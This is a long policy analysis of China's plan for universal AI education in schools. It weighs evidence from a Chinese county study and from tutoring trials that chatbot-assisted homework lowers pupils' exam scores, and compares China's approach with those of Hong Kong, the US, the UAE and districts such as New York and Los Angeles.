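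Every pupil does this performance task under the same conditions, so it is much better than a questionnaire for comparing countries. It won't match China's definition of AI literacy exactly, because a pupil who is good at recognising false news could do well without knowing how a model learns from data.

No Chinese region seems to have announced that it will take this assessment. Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang took part in PISA in 2018, but the Chinese provinces that signed up for the 2022 round could not collect data because their schools were closed during the pandemic. A region can also join PISA without taking the extra subject. In 2018, only 27 of the 79 participating countries and economies took the global competence test.

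If the same four regions took part again, the results would cover some of the richest places in China, but not Gansu or rural Anhui. The test includes only one age group, and the OECD expects to publish the results in 2031, a year after China's deadline.

### What would show that the goal had been met

The ministry's 2024 notice aims to make AI education "basically" universal, so the ministry would first have to decide what percentage meets that goal. The most direct evidence would then be a count of lessons. Inspectors could visit a random sample of schools, including village schools, and compare the timetable with pupils' work and with what pupils remember doing.

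Showing that pupils are AI-literate would take a national test with performance tasks for each stage of schooling. To estimate the share of pupils who meet the standard in one province to within three percentage points, researchers would need about 1,100 pupils chosen individually at random. Choosing 25 pupils from each school is easier but requires a larger sample, because schoolmates have had the same lessons and tend to get similar results. If a fifth of the variation in results lies between schools, researchers would need about 6,200 pupils from 250 schools. Testing all three stages in all 31 provincial-level regions would then involve nearly 580,000 pupils. Marking their work would be a large task, but China has already assessed the digital literacy of 530,000 teachers in 19 regions.

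The first round should take place soon, ideally in 2027. Gansu promises that AI literacy will have "clearly improved" by 2030, and nobody can check that without an earlier result from a comparable test. The ministry should also publish results separately for rural and urban pupils, because a good national average could hide counties where few pupils meet the standard.

Local monitoring can't replace such a test if officials gain from good results. Gansu will judge local governments partly on what they achieve with AI in education, and will use the assessments when it distributes money and approves projects. In Ningbo, a port city in Zhejiang, the education bureau plans a digital system for monitoring and improving AI education. Its core inspection measures will include how well schools work with local industry, according to *宁波出台中小学人工智能教育行动 实现人工智能通识教育100%普及* (史 and 罗, 2026). A school could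 do well on that measure by arranging visits to an automated port, even if its pupils can't catch a chatbot's mistakes. People from outside the province should therefore mark at least some of the pupils' work.

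## What using AI does to learning

Even a good test of AI literacy wouldn't show whether using AI helps or harms pupils in their other subjects. The most detailed Chinese evidence on that comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a single county for up to 30 months. Pupils who started using generative AI got higher marks for homework, but the paper estimates that AI use lowered their monthly exam scores by 20%.

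### How the county study worked

The county is in central China and has more than a million people and an annual GDP per person of slightly less than $6,000. In late June 2025 its education bureau surveyed pupils at nine schools, which teach 90% of the county's secondary pupils. The survey asked when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they now spent on it. The bureau also supplied marks for monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework. Pupils download homework and hand it in online, so the system records how long each assignment takes.

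About 80% of the pupils had started using AI by then, at different times. The team could therefore use difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups' results change.

Suppose pupils who start using AI in January average 101 points in December and 78 in June. Pupils who never use it average 100 in December and 97 in June, perhaps because the June exam is harder. The first group falls by 23 points and the second by 3, so the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 20 points. The small gap in December doesn't affect this estimate, and neither does a harder June exam, because it lowers both groups' scores.

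Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison separately for each group of pupils who started in the same month, then averaged the results. They set the average score before AI use at 100, so a fall of 20 points is 20% of that average.

### Better homework and worse exams

Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and the average time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45, but their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. The exam losses grew for about half a year and then levelled off, which would make sense if pupils needed time to learn how to get a chatbot to do their homework.

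| Subject or group | Change in monthly exam scores |
|---|---|
| Social sciences, such as politics and geography | −27% |
| Mathematics and natural sciences | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |
| Junior high pupils | −24% |
| Senior high pupils | −17% |
| Top third of pupils before AI | −24% |
| Bottom third of pupils before AI | −16% |
| Pupils using AI for up to one hour a week | −5% |
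| Pupils using AI for five hours or more a week | −30% |

Boys lost slightly more than girls, mostly because they used AI more.

The team counted pupils as outsourcing their homework if they finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, which pupils without AI rarely did. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished that quickly, and half finished in under 45 minutes. Their homework scored about as well as a chatbot's answers to similar questions, but their exam marks were very low.

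Riley (2026) correctly reports the figure as half of AI users in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*. An earlier version of the essay, *The 50 Percent Problem*, overstated it as half of all pupils.

AI users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long, and better on homework, though they hadn't been stronger pupils beforehand. They may still have lost something by using AI. Before AI, the average assignment took 64 minutes, so many pupils must have taken longer. After more than five months of AI use, only four pupils took over 65 minutes, according to an email from Strömberg that Riley quotes. Among non-users, more time on homework went with better exam marks. A pupil who went from 70 minutes to 55 with AI could therefore do as well in exams as non-users who took 55 minutes, and still do worse than before.

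The lost homework time is also too small to explain the whole result. It is 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5–6% of these pupils' study time. Strömberg and colleagues suspect that pupils also outsourced other schoolwork, and that they learned less in class because they had practised less at home. They warn that making pupils spend longer on homework might not restore the learning.

Teachers had little chance of noticing the problem from homework. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest marks tended to do worst in exams. A similar pattern has appeared at the University of California, Berkeley, where the share of top grades in courses heavy on writing and programming has risen by 13 percentage points since ChatGPT appeared. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes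 two full years*.

### The zhongkao and gaokao results

The study's best-known figures, falls of 24% in zhongkao scores and 18% in gaokao scores, apply only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years. The average AI user scored about 7% lower in each exam. Riley's summary wrongly presents the larger figures as the fall in "overall student performance". Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered monthly exam scores across all the county's pupils by about 10% by June 2025.

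It makes sense that entrance exam marks would fall more slowly, because the exams cover several years of work and a pupil who began using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI. But the evidence is weaker than for the monthly exams. Each pupil sits an entrance exam only once, so the team had to use monthly exam marks as the baseline and couldn't check whether the two groups had been following the same trend beforehand.

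The dates are a bigger problem. A pupil with two years of AI use in June 2025 must have started by June 2023. Doubao, one of the county's most popular chatbots, didn't launch until August 2023, and people in mainland China could use ChatGPT only by getting around the block on it. Some pupils may have done that or found another tool, but the 24% and 18% figures still come from a small, unusual group, some of whom may have misremembered when they started.

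The same problem affects the most hopeful finding, that the estimated loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. This could mean that pupils and teachers were adapting. But pupils with five months' use in February 2023 would have started in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. To check that the improvement wasn't due to a changing mix of pupils, the team followed one fixed group, but that group dated its first use to October 2022, also before ChatGPT came out. The 16% is more believable than the 25%, because pupils who started in January 2025 had several good Chinese chatbots to choose from. It's therefore unclear whether the harm has lessened.

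### Whether AI caused the fall

Press reports disagree about whether the study shows that AI caused the drop in exam results. Rogelberg (2026) stated this as fact in the headline *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*. Stan wrote that the research doesn't show this, though Strömberg and colleagues do present their estimates as causal.

Nobody randomly assigned pupils to use AI, so the causal claim depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that without AI, the scores of pupils who took it up would have changed in the same way as those of pupils who didn't. No one can test this directly, because no one can see how the AI users would have scored without it.

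Students who later used AI were reassuringly similar to those who did not. In the ten months before first use, the two groups' exam scores were almost identical, about 0.2% apart, and moved together. The groups were also similar in sex, family background and earlier marks. A simple comparison of users and non-users in June 2025 would have lacked these checks, so the study is stronger than Stan's description suggests.

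Another change in pupils' lives around the time they started using AI could still have affected their schoolwork. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Their absence might lead a child both to start using AI for help and to do worse at school. A first smartphone could have a similar effect, since it gives a pupil games and videos as well as chatbots.

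Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large falls almost never happened without AI. Only five pupils who weren't using it saw their average score drop by more than 20% over six months. That count includes 2022 and 2023, when few pupils used AI but parents presumably left home about as often. Demombynes accepts most of this and thinks other shocks probably played a very minor role, though the true effect could be somewhat smaller. The reply is strong, but five such falls among thousands of teenagers is surprisingly few, so the exam records are worth checking against another county's.

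Self-reported dates are a weakness even for pupils who started later. Teachers told pupils to look up when they registered with each app, but nobody checked that they did. If pupils had given dates that were too late, their scores should have started falling before the reported date, but the scores didn't. Dates that were too early would make the harm seem to build up more slowly than it did. Neither pattern would reveal a pupil who remembered when their marks got worse and guessed that they had started using AI just before.

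Henkel (2026) raises two more limits in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, a podcast with the researcher Alyssa Van Camp. First, the online platform measures homework time only indirectly, from when a pupil opens an assignment to when they hand it in, so a dinner break counts as homework time. Second, the paper contains little information about the quality of the exams. This is less of a worry, because the team found a similar loss, about 23%, in county-wide exams that were the same at every school.

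### How large is the effect?

The fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores normally vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would put a previously average pupil below about 92% of the group. Demombynes compares the fall with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Riley compares it with estimated pandemic losses in the United States of about 0.25 in mathematics and 0.13 in reading, but admits that the comparison is rough.

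The effect looks larger partly because the fall is divided by the variation in pupils' averages across seven to nine subjects, which vary less than their marks in any one subject. For mathematics alone, the effect is 0.84 standard deviations, a fairer figure to compare with other research. A fall of that size would still put an average pupil behind about 80% of the group.

The effect looks bigger when measured against the spread of scores before AI. The figure of 1.4 standard deviations uses a standard deviation of about 15 points, which AI use had already widened. In September 2022, when almost no one used AI, the standard deviation was only 10 or 11 points. By that measure, a fall of 20 points is nearly two standard deviations, which is very large for a change in how teenagers do their homework.

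The background data also put about half of the families' monthly incomes under ¥500 (roughly $73), which looks too low given the county's output per head. The main estimates don't use income, but an error in the income data would be a reason to recheck the other records.

Riley asked three education researchers to review the method, and all three approved of it. The finding that outsourcing homework harms learning seems sound and fits what researchers already know about the value of practice, but the size of the harm is much less certain. FutureEd describes similar evidence from America, in work by Sina Rismanchian and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with over four million users a year. They compared pupils' practice and test results before and after ChatGPT arrived. The comparison suggests that many pupils now finish assignments faster while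 learning less.

### The survey of 320,000 pupils

In a much larger survey of more than 320,000 pupils across China, those who used AI at least three times a week scored lower on memory, comprehension, analysis and creativity than those who used it less, according to Stan. Stan doesn't say who ran the survey, how large the differences were, or whether pupils took a test or rated themselves. The survey may be the pupils' part of the 650,000 responses that the China National Academy of Educational Sciences collected in 2025, but that is a guess based on the numbers.

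With a sample this big, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the sample's size can't show whether AI use or lower scores came first. Pupils who find schoolwork hard may use AI more often, and they would score lower in the survey even if AI had no effect on them. Age could also distort the comparison if the researchers compared teenagers with younger children.

In the county, pupils with the best marks were slightly more likely to take up AI than those with the worst, and they started two or three months earlier. That makes it less likely that weaker pupils simply use AI more. But pupils who take up AI may not use it three times a week, and the county's results may not hold for the whole country. To learn more from the survey, researchers would have to question the same pupils a year later and see whether those who had increased their use had fallen behind.

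### Trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, and they suggest that AI's effect depends heavily on what it does when a pupil gets stuck. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one with about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot that would give them the answers. They did much better on the practice problems, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without the chatbot than pupils who had never had AI. A second group used a version that gave hints and followed teachers' notes on how to explain each problem. That group did no worse on the exam than pupils without AI.

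Bastani's team compared the first group to pilots who depend too much on autopilot, Barshay wrote in the Hechinger Report. American regulators have recommended that pilots use autopilot less so that they don't forget how to fly.

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. Riley dismisses the trial because it had only about 150 students, but a more important limitation is that Harvard students are a poor guide to how a 13-year-old uses Doubao at home.

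A British trial involved younger pupils but also more supervision. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) gave 165 pupils at five secondary schools help with mathematics by text chat. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and could rewrite it before sending. Pupils helped by the supervised AI solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by human tutors alone. Google made the AI, so it had an interest in the result. The method also requires an expert to approve every message, so it doesn't solve a school's shortage of teachers.

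The gains have been smaller where AI tutors became part of the ordinary school day. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) covers two years of mathematics lessons at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils used Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach instead of giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average pupil up two or three places in a group of 100. A later experiment found that an AI tutor can add some benefit to ordinary practice software, but only if the exercises make pupils learn from their mistakes (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026).

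Software without a chatbot can do more than that. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) reports a large Indian trial in which state schools timetabled lessons with a program that adjusts to each pupil. After 18 months, pupils had gained 0.22 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.20 in Hindi.

Chinese results are less encouraging for schools that hope AI can replace scarce teachers. In *Putting AI to the Test* (2026), Ma, Feng and colleagues randomly divided 8,647 pupils in 315 rural primary classes into three groups. The first used mathematics software that chose suitable exercises with AI, the second used software that gave everyone the same exercises, and the third did other activities. The AI software brought no significant gain, and the trial was precise enough to rule out anything more than a trivial one. Average pupils may have learned less from it than from the ordinary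 software.

The trial lasted only from April to June 2021, according to its registration, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (Loyalka, 2023). The AI of the time could pick the next exercise but couldn't discuss it with the pupil. The result is therefore a reason for caution about personalised exercises, but it doesn't show how AI agents like the one at Qinqing High School affect learning.

Such programmes often look better than they are, partly because schools usually give pupils extra study time and a helper along with the software, as Ma, Fairlie and colleagues point out in *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech* (2024). Their trial with over 4,000 rural Chinese pupils compared computer exercises with similar work on paper. The whole programme helped, but the computer itself added little or nothing. A county could perhaps get much of the benefit from a supervised hour of worksheets, which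 costs far less than a tablet for every child.

A more relevant trial took place just before the zhongkao of 2026. In *Learning with Machines*, Chen (2026) registered an experiment with 880 ninth graders at eight rural schools. About half were to spend two hours of evening study with Doubao, taking a short test, practising problems at their level, and then taking another test. Research assistants supervised these sessions. The other students studied on their own with a teacher in the room. The main outcome will be the students' zhongkao scores, and the trial is large enough to detect a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations. The registration, last updated in July, contains no results.

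Reviews of the research need careful reading. Two researchers at Hangzhou Normal University combined 51 studies in a widely read analysis and claimed that ChatGPT had a positive effect on learning. A journal has retracted the analysis, according to NEPC, an American education policy centre, but Strömberg and colleagues still cite it. Riley mentions a Stanford review that found credible evidence of cause and effect in only 20 of more than 800 studies. By November 2026, Education Week was reporting a Stanford count of 52 out of 1,686. Pupils in those 52 studies generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

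### Do lessons about AI change how pupils use it?

China's plan could reduce the harm if lessons about AI persuaded pupils to do more of their own homework. The county study measured how pupils used AI tools they had chosen themselves, not whether lessons changed their behaviour. It ended in June 2025, before even Beijing's required lessons had begun, so its results are not evidence that AI education has failed.

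Whether lessons in AI can help depends on why pupils outsource their homework to it. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils who kept doing their own work may have been more motivated, had stricter parents, known more about how outsourcing harms learning, or been better at learning with AI. They think motivation is the least likely explanation, because the two groups had similar marks before AI. Lessons could teach pupils about the harm and how to learn with AI.

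Pupils seem to lack that knowledge. The Turkish pupils who learned less with the chatbot didn't realise it. Other research has found that students often take the effort of working something out as a sign that they are learning badly, so easy work with a chatbot can feel like progress. A teacher could show a class the difference by having pupils do ten problems with a chatbot's answers and ten without, then take a closed-book quiz on both sets a week later. This would fit the literacy framework well, since pupils are supposed to decide which parts of a task to give to AI.

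But pupils may outsource homework even when they know it harms their learning. Free AI tutors already exist in China, and most of the county's pupils preferred general chatbots that answer immediately. Pupils with heavy study loads are also more likely to have AI write their homework, and a lesson on critical thinking doesn't reduce their workload. Riley thinks it is a mistake to expect much from training children to use AI properly.

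Strömberg and colleagues propose telling pupils about the long-term cost, giving closed-book exams more weight, and having adults monitor how long pupils spend on homework rather than their marks. Giving exams more weight seems the weakest idea for China, because the zhongkao and gaokao already carry more weight than almost any other school exam in the world, and the county's pupils outsourced their homework anyway. Monitoring homework time is more promising where parents are at home, though pupils could soon learn to leave an assignment open for an hour.

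A course can be worthwhile without reaching every pupil. If the 81% who outsource their work account for the whole 20% fall in exam scores, each of them loses about 25% on average. Persuading one in five of them to do their own work would reduce the overall average loss from 20% to 16%, on the optimistic assumption that their scores would recover completely.

To find out, researchers could give the course to some schools this year and others next year, choosing the order at random, and compare the two groups' homework times and closed-book exam marks. A test of AI literacy alone wouldn't be enough, because a pupil can explain why outsourcing work to AI is harmful and still do it.

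Chen's trial may offer early evidence on whether guided practice can change how pupils use AI. All 880 pupils report how often and why they use AI on their own, and whether they worry about depending on it. If those who spent weeks practising with Doubao under supervision go on to use it differently at home, that would suggest guided practice can change habits, though it wouldn't show the effect of eight ordinary AI lessons a year.

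## China's reasons and what other countries do

China's government ordered AI lessons without waiting for good evidence on how AI affects learning, because most of its reasons have little to do with exam marks. Officials want China to produce its own inventions, gain an advantage over foreign rivals, train workers who can use AI, and make schooling fairer. Teaching AI to every child serves some of these aims much better than others.

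### The reasons officials give

At a Politburo session mainly about technology in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI education at all levels to keep cultivating talent, according to a summary by CSIS, an American think tank. *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025) reported that Xi wanted China to rely on itself and overcome its difficulties with high-end chips and basic software. *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* identifies the United States as the rival and reports that Beijing hopes early exposure will lead to home-grown breakthroughs. The ministry's 2024 notice had a more modest aim, which was to foster "a cohort of young people with potential for AI innovation", in CSET's translation.

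Xinhua's *Chinese youth learning to think with AI* (2026) traces these hopes to China's experience of falling behind in the Industrial Revolution, and quotes a 1980s slogan that the spread of computers "should start with children".

The economic aim is broader. The Action Plan calls for "high-quality talent capable of succeeding in the intelligence age", in CSET's translation. Man, writing in Macao Magazine, describes the goal as a generation that can work alongside intelligent machines. That would involve nearly every future worker, though most wouldn't need to know how to build a model.

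Officials also present the plan as a way to ensure equal learning opportunities for all citizens, as Zou (2026) reported in China Daily. ChinaTalk's more cynical explanation is that better schools are popular. In a survey of 1,800 rural mothers, over 95% wanted their child to go to college. Chinese families spend an average of 17.1% of their income on education. The anthropologist Andrew Kipnis told ChinaTalk that education reform is "a way of keeping people happy". Parents can see a new smart blackboard immediately, but they won't know for years whether their child will get into a university.

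ChinaTalk doubts that AI will make admissions fairer. University cut-offs move with everyone's results, so if AI raised all pupils' marks equally, the same pupils would get in. That seems right about admissions, but a village child who understands more mathematics is better off even if their rank stays the same.

### Do lessons for everyone lead to breakthroughs?

The best argument for universal lessons is that nobody knows in advance which children will be good at AI. If one pupil in 10,000 could become a leading researcher, and half of those children would not otherwise learn about AI through coding clubs or ambitious parents, teaching all 198.5 million pupils would reach about 10,000 more talented children. Many of them would probably live in the countryside.

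But eight lessons a year can only interest a child in AI. Research takes years of mathematics and programming, and the children who get furthest often start outside school. Wang Hansen, an eighth grader from Jiangsu, reached the finals of a national AI challenge in August 2026 with a shopping-mall sign that detects crowds. He had begun visual programming in second grade, years before the ministry's notice, and moved on to Python in fifth grade and C++ in middle school. Xinhua reported that some parents hire private Python tutors. About 170,000 students entered the challenge, fewer than one in a thousand of China's pupils, and nearly 8,000 reached the finals. Contests like this do much more to identify future researchers than compulsory lessons do, but they favour families who can pay for preparation.

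Other evidence suggests that compulsory lessons aren't necessary for breakthroughs. The developers at DeepSeek and other leading Chinese AI companies grew up without them, as did their American counterparts. The United States also gets much of its talent from abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, shows that more than half of new PhDs in AI software fields at American universities went to people from other countries. The report counts only 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, so a change in a few good graduate schools could matter more to research than a change in every primary school.

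Nobody seems to have tested whether universal AI lessons produce more top researchers. The answer won't be known by 2030, because a student who started tenth grade in autumn 2025 would finish a doctorate in about 2037.

Some analysts doubt that the lessons will work even as a first step. Reuters found many Chinese educators struggling to use AI without reinforcing the rote learning that the government wants to leave behind. ChinaTalk quotes a student volunteer who taught AI to a rural class by video and asked the local teacher what to watch out for. The teacher said there was nothing, because the pupils were "quite obedient". The volunteer thought one lesson would make a negligible difference to children taught this way. Aguilar, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2025), argued that students who use AI because of outside pressure may not learn why it works the way it does, and that curious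 students are more likely to innovate. Aguilar was discussing higher education, but the argument applies at least as well to a 12-year-old who memorizes a definition of machine learning for a test.

Supporters of an early start argue that children could become fluent in AI as they do in a language. Weipeng Yang, who studies AI in early childhood, told eSchool News (2025) that children who start young will "understand how AI thinks". In pilot programmes in mainland China, four-year-olds have talked to chatbots and played with robots. The comparison with language is weak, because people who learn French as adults usually keep an accent, but there is no similar evidence that people who first train a model at 18 are at a lasting disadvantage. A column in the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, instead praises China's planned approach over the cautious pilots in Western schools. Planning does make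 it more likely that lessons reach every school, though they might still be taught by rote.

Universal lessons therefore suit the economic aim best. They could give most future workers some idea of what AI can do and when to distrust it, which is also a goal of the literacy framework. Finding exceptional researchers requires a more selective approach. Hong Kong's plan includes both AI education for all students and a "talent pool" at each school to identify pupils with unusual promise.

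### Compulsory lessons elsewhere

Hong Kong runs its own school system, and its Education Bureau published a separate blueprint, *中小學數字教育發展藍圖*, in June 2026. The blueprint closely follows national policy but works differently. The table compares Hong Kong with mainland China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The American and UAE entries come mostly from a Stanford HAI report, which covers the period up to early 2026.

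| | Mainland China | United States | UAE | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes, where a province or city requires it | No national requirement | Yes, since the 2025–26 school year | Publicly funded schools must plan for it |
| From what age? | About 6 in Beijing, 9 in Shanghai | Varies; often only in high school | Every grade | The start of primary school |
| Hours for pupils | 8 lessons a year in Beijing; 30 in each of two grades in Shanghai | No national minimum | No figure in the AI Index | No minimum among the blueprint's planned actions |
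| Money | Mostly local budgets | Priority in federal grants; five states fund teacher training | No figure in the AI Index | HK$2 billion ($256 million) set aside |
| Who decides? | The ministry sets the aim, provinces and cities the hours | States and school districts | The national government | The Education Bureau, with plans by each school |

Hong Kong sets stricter requirements for teachers than for pupils. From the 2026–27 school year, teachers must spend at least 30 of their 150 training hours every three years on digital education, including AI. Inspections of schools' digital education will follow in 2027–28. Each publicly funded school can get HK$500,000 (about $64,000) for AI teaching tools and pupils' activities. Mainland China's Action Plan sets no comparable sum per school or minimum training hours per teacher.

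Hong Kong also expects pupils to learn about AI "hallucinations", or confident mistakes, in junior secondary school, whereas the mainland framework doesn't cover how generative AI works until senior high. For the youngest pupils, it recommends activities without computers and advises against long periods on electronic devices.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 to promote AI education. It set up a White House task force and a national AI challenge for students, and told federal agencies to give AI priority in grants and teacher preparation. It did not require any school to teach AI. States and districts decide that, and most have done little so far. By January 2026, 45 states had computer science standards, but only six contained much about AI and ten didn't mention it.

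### AI in other lessons

The well-known programmes in South Korea and Estonia are mostly about learning with AI. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in primary schools in March 2025, then reversed course within months after parents and teachers objected. ChinaTalk puts the cost at $850 million. Because the government started with a national rollout, problems that a few pilot schools might have revealed affected the whole country. China usually tries things locally first, which is slower and leaves schools unequal but limits that risk.

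Estonia began with a pilot programme, AI Leap, which gave 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers access to AI learning applications in 2025–26. Japan promised every pupil a device before bringing in AI teaching tools, according to ChinaTalk. China hasn't made that promise, and a 2024 review found its rural schools short of 8.5 million computers.

### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

America's two largest school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, up to eighth grade, for the 2026–27 school year (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. The city makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities, multilingual learners and career programmes such as computer science.

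Up to 50,000 high-school students can use AI in pilot classes with a trained teacher. One English program is limited to 15 minutes a week, and another pilot has students spend a term designing AI solutions to local problems. A group that includes parents, teachers and students will study the results and recommend what to do next.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle-school pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The Tennessee study of Khanmigo did find small gains in middle schools.

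Los Angeles went further and barred all its pupils from using generative AI for the year. Pupils aged 13 or over could previously use approved tools after a course on digital citizenship, K-12 Dive reported. The ban surprised Kelly Gonez, who chairs the school board's AI committee, though she largely agreed with it, according to LAist. Her committee is due to propose a longer-term policy by next year. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

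The bans will be hard to enforce because so many ordinary digital tools now include AI, as Klein (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. The Los Angeles ban applies to school devices, so it doesn't stop a pupil from using a chatbot on a phone at home, and China has the same problem with homework.

New York and China both restrict younger children's use of AI, and China's guide rules out independent use in primary school. They differ more in their lessons about AI. All New York high-school students will have access to two 45-minute classes a year on AI's abilities, biases and risks, a quarter of the number Beijing requires. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says every high-school student should learn to use AI responsibly. A council member also mentioned AI literacy for younger pupils, but the mayor's office gave details only for high schools.

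### How far ahead is China?

Reuters wrote that China's push "far outpaces efforts in the West", but it compares China only with the United States. It says US schools rely on decentralized, nonbinding guidance and lack dedicated funding or state-level teacher standards, citing the AI Index's description of a study of state policies. That passage says there is no state-level funding or standard for training teachers in AI, but two pages earlier the AI Index counts five states that had set aside money for such training. The claim that schools lack dedicated funding is therefore too strong, although five states out of fifty is still not many.

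The AI Index also slightly overstates China's mandate. Its summary says that China mandated AI education from 2025–26, but the chapter names only Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou. The UAE introduced its requirement for every grade at once, so Reuters's claim that China has a degree of official coordination "unseen elsewhere" is believable only if China is compared with countries of similar size.

China's lead is smaller in funding. Local governments pay about 85% of public education spending, according to ChinaTalk, which warns that poor counties may get orders without the means to carry them out. That happened in the early 2000s, when central and local governments spent nearly 2 billion yuan on DVD players, satellite receivers and internet equipment for rural pilot schools. They left training and maintenance to the schools, and much of the equipment fell into disuse. The AI Index warns that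 the quality of AI teaching in America depends on local resources, and the same is true in China.

None of this shows which country's pupils know more about AI. No common test has compared them, and PISA 2029 will do so only if a Chinese region takes part. The AI Index says the data are too limited for a full assessment, and it often uses computer science as a substitute. In 2024–25, 60% of American public high schools offered a basic computer science course, but only 6.1% of students in the 42 states that reported data were enrolled in the subject. A student with a daily class for a year could have about 180 lessons, nearly twice the minimum number of AI lessons Beijing requires over twelve years. Those lessons might include little about AI, but they would teach programming, which a future researcher needs. Most other American students would get nothing comparable. So China may well be doing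 more for the average pupil without being ahead in preparing the few who might make breakthroughs.
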